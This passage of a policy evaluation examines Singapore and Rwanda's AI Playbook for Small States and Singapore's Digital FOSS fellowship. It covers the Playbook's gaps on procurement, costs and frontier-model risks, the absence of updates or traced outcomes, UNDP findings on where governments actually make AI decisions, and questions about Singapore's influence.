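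This may simply be because governments with established AI programmes have more to write about, or because some members sent comments without offering an example. But the boxes mostly describe what governments launched or intended and include very little about what failed, and none cites an independent evaluation.

The Playbook gives no costs, even for options such as building a data centre or renting cloud capacity. It also gives little guidance on the order in which to do things, beyond calling skills and infrastructure a good place to start. The order matters because some of its suggestions depend on others. For example, a country that gave companies access to government datasets before it had a data protection law could expose its citizens' records, but the Playbook covers these two steps in separate chapters and doesn't link them.

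The Playbook's most serious omission is guidance on buying AI from foreign suppliers, which is how most small states will get it. UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), which draws on work with 11 countries and territories, finds that officials make many of the most important AI governance decisions in procurement offices, supplier contracts and software updates. In a follow-up note, UNDP reports that people it consulted in Trinidad and Tobago, one of the Playbook's contributors, saw procurement as a way to govern AI without waiting for legislation. For example, a ministry can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier agrees to testing, or to hand over the ministry's data if the service closes.

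UNDP published this work almost two years after the Playbook, but the problem was not new. Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* notes that failed projects, inexperienced suppliers and costly lock-in troubled government technology purchases even before AI. Rwanda had just lost Babyl. The New Times reported that Rwandan officials were also discussing a possible digital identity project with CrimsonLogic, a technology company, during the visit to Singapore on which the two countries announced the Playbook. Advice on contracts would have been useful to Rwanda, which co-wrote the Playbook.

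The Playbook says almost nothing about severe risks from the most advanced AI models. It mentions cyber-attacks and lists safety and alignment research among the nine parts of Singapore's governance framework, but does not discuss models that could help someone make a biological weapon or that might escape their developers' control. Few FOSS members have companies capable of building such models, which is an argument for leaving the subject out. But members would still suffer the consequences of an accident or attack, and their diplomats take part in negotiations on the subject. Because the Playbook aims to strengthen small states' voice, it should have included a page on what to ask of the countries and companies that build these models.

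The two governments have a reasonable answer to much of this criticism. They call the Playbook an initial "seed" for discussion and a "living document", promise periodic updates and invite members to contribute through an online form. A short, cautious first edition was also easier to produce in nine months for such a varied membership. New contributions could fill the gaps on costs, procurement and the missing regions. But the Rwandan health box was already wrong on the day of publication, so an editor would also have to check the existing examples.

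## How the two are connected and what they have changed

IMDA runs the Fellowship and produced the Playbook with Rwanda, and both are intended for the same 108 countries. In the Playbook's last chapter, IMDA advises small states to make up for scarce resources through "mutual capacity building", in which each country helps the others with what it does well, and gives the Fellowship and the Executive Programme as an example. Few other connections are documented.

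Fellows may have supplied some of the Playbook's material. The first Fellowship took place in 2023, before Singapore began consulting members, so officials who had recently spent a week there comparing policies were obvious people to ask. The preface traces the idea for the Playbook to "Digital FOSS leaders" who noticed a growing interest in what other governments had done about AI. One of the endorsements comes from Luke Daunivalu, Fiji's Permanent Representative in Geneva, and the Fellowship recruits from posts like his.

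However, IMDA thanks countries and ministries for their contributions and does not mention fellows. Singapore could have consulted members simply by writing to their governments. Without a list of fellows, outsiders cannot check whether the countries that sent fellows to Singapore also contributed.

IMDA's lecturers may also teach from the Playbook. The second course with the ITU was due to start six weeks after the launch and promised lessons from other small states, which the Playbook's national examples would have suited. ITU's description of the course does not name the Playbook, but the organisers may have written it before the guide came out. The lecturers would probably have used a guide that their own agency had just published, but there is no public reading list to confirm this.

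### The Playbook since its launch

Teo announced the Singapore Digital Gateway, a website for foreign policymakers, on 25 September 2025 at the New York meeting that launched the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The site opened with more than 30 resources in two sections, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches Digital Platform to Share Resources with Countries for Inclusive Development* (2025). The AI section includes the Playbook, Singapore's national AI strategy, AI Verify and Project Moonshot. The digital government section includes the design of Singapore's digital identity system and free software for making online forms and government websites.

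Roy Choudhury (2025) reports in *Singapore launches gateway to provide countries access to digital resources* that other governments often ask Singapore how it built its digital services, and that Teo wanted a sustainable way to answer them. Some FOSS members suggested what the gateway should include. It lists the Playbook, though this does not show that anyone uses it. The gateway also offers training, which the ministry plans to deliver with partners including UNDP and the World Bank, so it could connect the Playbook with teaching more visibly than the Fellowship has.

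Two weeks later, Singaporean delegate Charine Yong told the UN General Assembly's committee on economic and development questions that Singapore and Rwanda had launched the Playbook the year before (Yong, 2025, *Statement by Ms Charine Yong*). She did not name a country that had applied it.

The promised updates to the AI Playbook, a "living document", do not seem to have appeared in the two years since its publication, which is a long time for guidance on AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued AI Playbook for Small States*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists only the Playbook's publication in September 2024. Singapore has revised a similar guide in the meantime. Yong told the committee about version 2.0 of a Digital Inclusion Playbook, which Singapore produced with UNDP. It has examples from more than thirty countries, while the AI Playbook has boxes on ten.

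No government has clearly credited the Playbook or the Fellowship for a national AI strategy, law or institution. Mauritius contributed an example to the Playbook and has since launched a national AI strategy. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* (2026) reports that UNDP gave the government technical support and helped it consult widely on adopting AI in priority industries, but does not mention the Playbook. Trinidad and Tobago, another contributor, is developing a national AI framework, and UNDP credits support from the EU and CAF, a Latin American development bank. UNDP naturally emphasises its own part, and officials in both countries may have read the Playbook. Even if a strategy cited the Playbook, its effect would be hard to isolate because so many advisers were involved.

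### Outputs and outcomes

Singapore mostly reports how many officials attended its training, how many countries they came from, and what it has published for them. The foreign ministry's figures are similar. Wong (2026), in *Singapore renews training programmes for Pacific island officials*, reports that nearly 10,000 Pacific officials have taken part in the Singapore Cooperation Programme and related schemes since 1992. That is a large number for a region of small governments, but it doesn't measure what those officials did differently afterwards.

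Nobody has publicly traced a specific outcome to the Fellowship or the Playbook. Such an outcome could be a data protection rule that a regulator now enforces, a chatbot that a ministry tested and decided not to buy, or wording that small states proposed in negotiations and other countries accepted. The lack of a traced outcome is weak evidence of failure, because new laws take years and few small governments publish how they reach decisions. IMDA could learn a lot by asking former fellows, a year after they return home, what they have changed and what obstacles they faced.

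The design of a course also affects how easy its results are to see. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, runs six-month programmes for public officials from Africa and small island states. According to ITU's directory of UN work on AI, participants receive mentoring while they use UNESCO's assessment tools on a real problem in their own country. They should therefore finish with a piece of work that others can inspect, whereas participants in IMDA's five-day courses with the ITU leave with a quiz score.

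UNDP complains in *Seeing Around the Bend* that most AI training for governments is "shallow awareness-raising". UNDP has an interest in saying this because it offers its own training, but the description reasonably fits the fellowship, a week in which AI is one subject among many.

Singapore runs more specialised courses outside Digital FOSS. In February 2025, 21 senior officials spent five days on AI and data governance in a programme that Singapore's foreign ministry ran with Japan, according to IPOS International's *MFA x JSPP21 2025* (2025). AI Singapore, a national research and training programme, has agreed with UNDP to expand AI learning in six pilot countries in Southeast Asia, the Pacific and the Caribbean. Wong says that a package for small island states will include tailored courses on AI for governance from April 2027. These courses should give officials more time on AI, but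 they are separate from the Fellowship, so their results would not be evidence that the Fellowship works.

### Where governments decide about AI

UNDP's recent work raises a further doubt about whether the Fellowship and the Playbook reach decision-makers. For *Small States, Big Signals*, UNDP held workshops, stakeholder sessions and other meetings with eleven countries and territories. This work was part of a programme that began in early 2025 by collecting accounts of AI-related harms from practitioners in 60 countries. Misinformation was the largest category, at 26% of submissions, followed by gaps in governance at 23%, according to UNDP's *AI Trust and Safety Re-Imagination Programme*.

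Besides the procurement offices and supplier contracts, UNDP points to informal choices by civil servants who use AI without clear guidance or an approval process. For example, an official who pastes a citizen's file into a chatbot has made a data protection decision that the responsible minister may never hear about. A national strategy will not prevent this unless someone turns it into instructions for staff.

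The examples include two countries closely involved in the Playbook. In Trinidad and Tobago, several institutions share the oversight of AI and have trouble coordinating. UNDP found a similar problem in Rwanda, which needed clearer arrangements for coordinating institutions on AI risk and for passing problems up to someone who could deal with them. The Playbook omits procurement, and it has no focal point on coordination either. It does include a box on New Zealand, where the officials who lead on digital government, data, information security, procurement and privacy issued joint guidance on generative AI. IMDA could have developed this example further, because any government can bring the equivalent officials together, however little money it has.

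UNDP also ran a two-day workshop on AI risks in Samoa in November 2025, though it is unclear whether Samoa was one of the eleven. UNDP adviser Jennifer Louie told participants that most solutions from the global north do not apply in their part of the world, according to UNDP's *Strengthening Samoa's readiness for AI risks* (2025). If Louie is right, the Playbook's reliance on examples from rich countries is a practical weakness as well as an imbalance.

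This evidence is limited because UNDP drew on countries that took part in its own programme, and its summary says that "many" important decisions happen outside policy frameworks without giving a count. Its companion study of 26 national assessments also describes AI entering governments through procurement and suppliers' platforms, but UNDP cautions that those countries are not a representative sample either. Neither study evaluates the Playbook.

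UNDP is not a complete outsider either. It contributed to the Playbook, and in Narayan (2026), *Building Digital Foundations in Small Island Digital States 2.0*, its technology centre in Singapore acknowledges support from Singapore's foreign ministry. But as a partner of Singapore, UNDP has little reason to invent a finding that is awkward for Singapore's own guide.

Policy frameworks still have some use despite this finding. Procurement staff need to know what to ask a supplier, and a senior official returning from the Fellowship may be able to instruct them. The natural addition would be training for the people who write and manage the contracts.

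Better contracts would not solve everything, though. GovInsider argues that the usual advice on digital sovereignty, to stay free to switch providers, assumes a country has other providers to switch to. A ministry with a single bidder has little bargaining power. Several small states asking for the same contract terms might have more, and Digital FOSS would be a sensible place to draft those terms.

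### Singapore's help and Singapore's influence

Singapore justifies this work by arguing that small states need practical skills and a collective voice. Balakrishnan argued most fully for a collective voice at a cyber security conference in October 2026. *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states* (Chee, 2026) reports that he said not even the superpowers will control every layer of the technology, so countries will continue to depend on one another. He also said that a few states and companies should not write the rules for everyone. He compared the wealth and power of today's technology companies with those of the British and Dutch East India Companies, which raised armies and governed territory, though he said he hoped the companies were not the same.

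Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid (2026), in *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem*, list the Playbook among the achievements that have made Singapore "a global reference point for AI governance". They also see Singapore's governance framework and safety work as signs of an ambition to shape global norms, and they mean this as praise. Their description of the Playbook is not entirely reliable, because it leaves out Rwanda and credits the guide with addressing the risks of frontier models, which the guide barely discusses. Still, their description raises the question of whether a guide for 108 countries also spreads one country's approach.

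There are some reasons to think so. The Playbook's examples of a governance framework and of testing tools both come from Singapore. The Gateway presents the Playbook as one of Singapore's digital initiatives, although other members supplied much of its content.

Singapore could also benefit if other countries adopted similar rules. In a statement printed in the Playbook, Slovakia's digital ministry says that building consensus on AI governance helps small states to "broaden interoperable markets for their businesses", which would include Singapore's. In *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*, Goh (2026) reports that Singapore will seek to align how Southeast Asian countries govern AI when it chairs ASEAN in 2027.

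But the Playbook is not binding, and 11 of its 14 national boxes describe countries other than Singapore. Governments can also inspect, change or ignore Singapore's testing tools. A poor country may reasonably prefer a free Singaporean tool to none.

The charge of undue influence, like the claim of success, lacks evidence, since nobody seems to have shown that governments adopted Singapore's framework because of the Playbook or the training. For now, the concern is mainly about whether small states are shown enough alternatives to choose from. A second edition could largely address this by comparing the strengths and drawbacks of Singapore's framework and testing tools with those of other countries.

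### Small states in the UN's talks on AI

The Playbook also promised to amplify small states' collective voice. Since governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an important place to use that voice has been the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first full meeting in July 2026. It is unclear whether small states acted together there. At the launch meeting in September 2025, Teo spoke as Singapore's minister and presented a Singaporean website.

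Singapore has continued to make the general case for rules. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly in September 2026 that they serve countries of every size better than "hard, crude power", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026). His best example of a small state getting results is the UN working group on the security of digital technology, which Singapore chaired from 2021 to 2025. Chee reports that Balakrishnan cited it as proof that a divided world can still agree on norms. As with Slovakia's work at the OECD, the influence came from chairing, and the credit belongs to one country's diplomats rather than to the forum's members as a group.

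Yong's statement in October 2025 shows how small states more often act together. She aligned Singapore with the statements of the Group of 77 and China (which represents developing countries), the Alliance of Small Island States, and ASEAN. FOSS, which takes no common positions, was not among them. Any influence Digital FOSS has on these talks is therefore likely to be indirect. For example, an ambassador might try out an argument on other fellows in Singapore and later persuade the island states to adopt it, but the UN's records would show only the island states' position.
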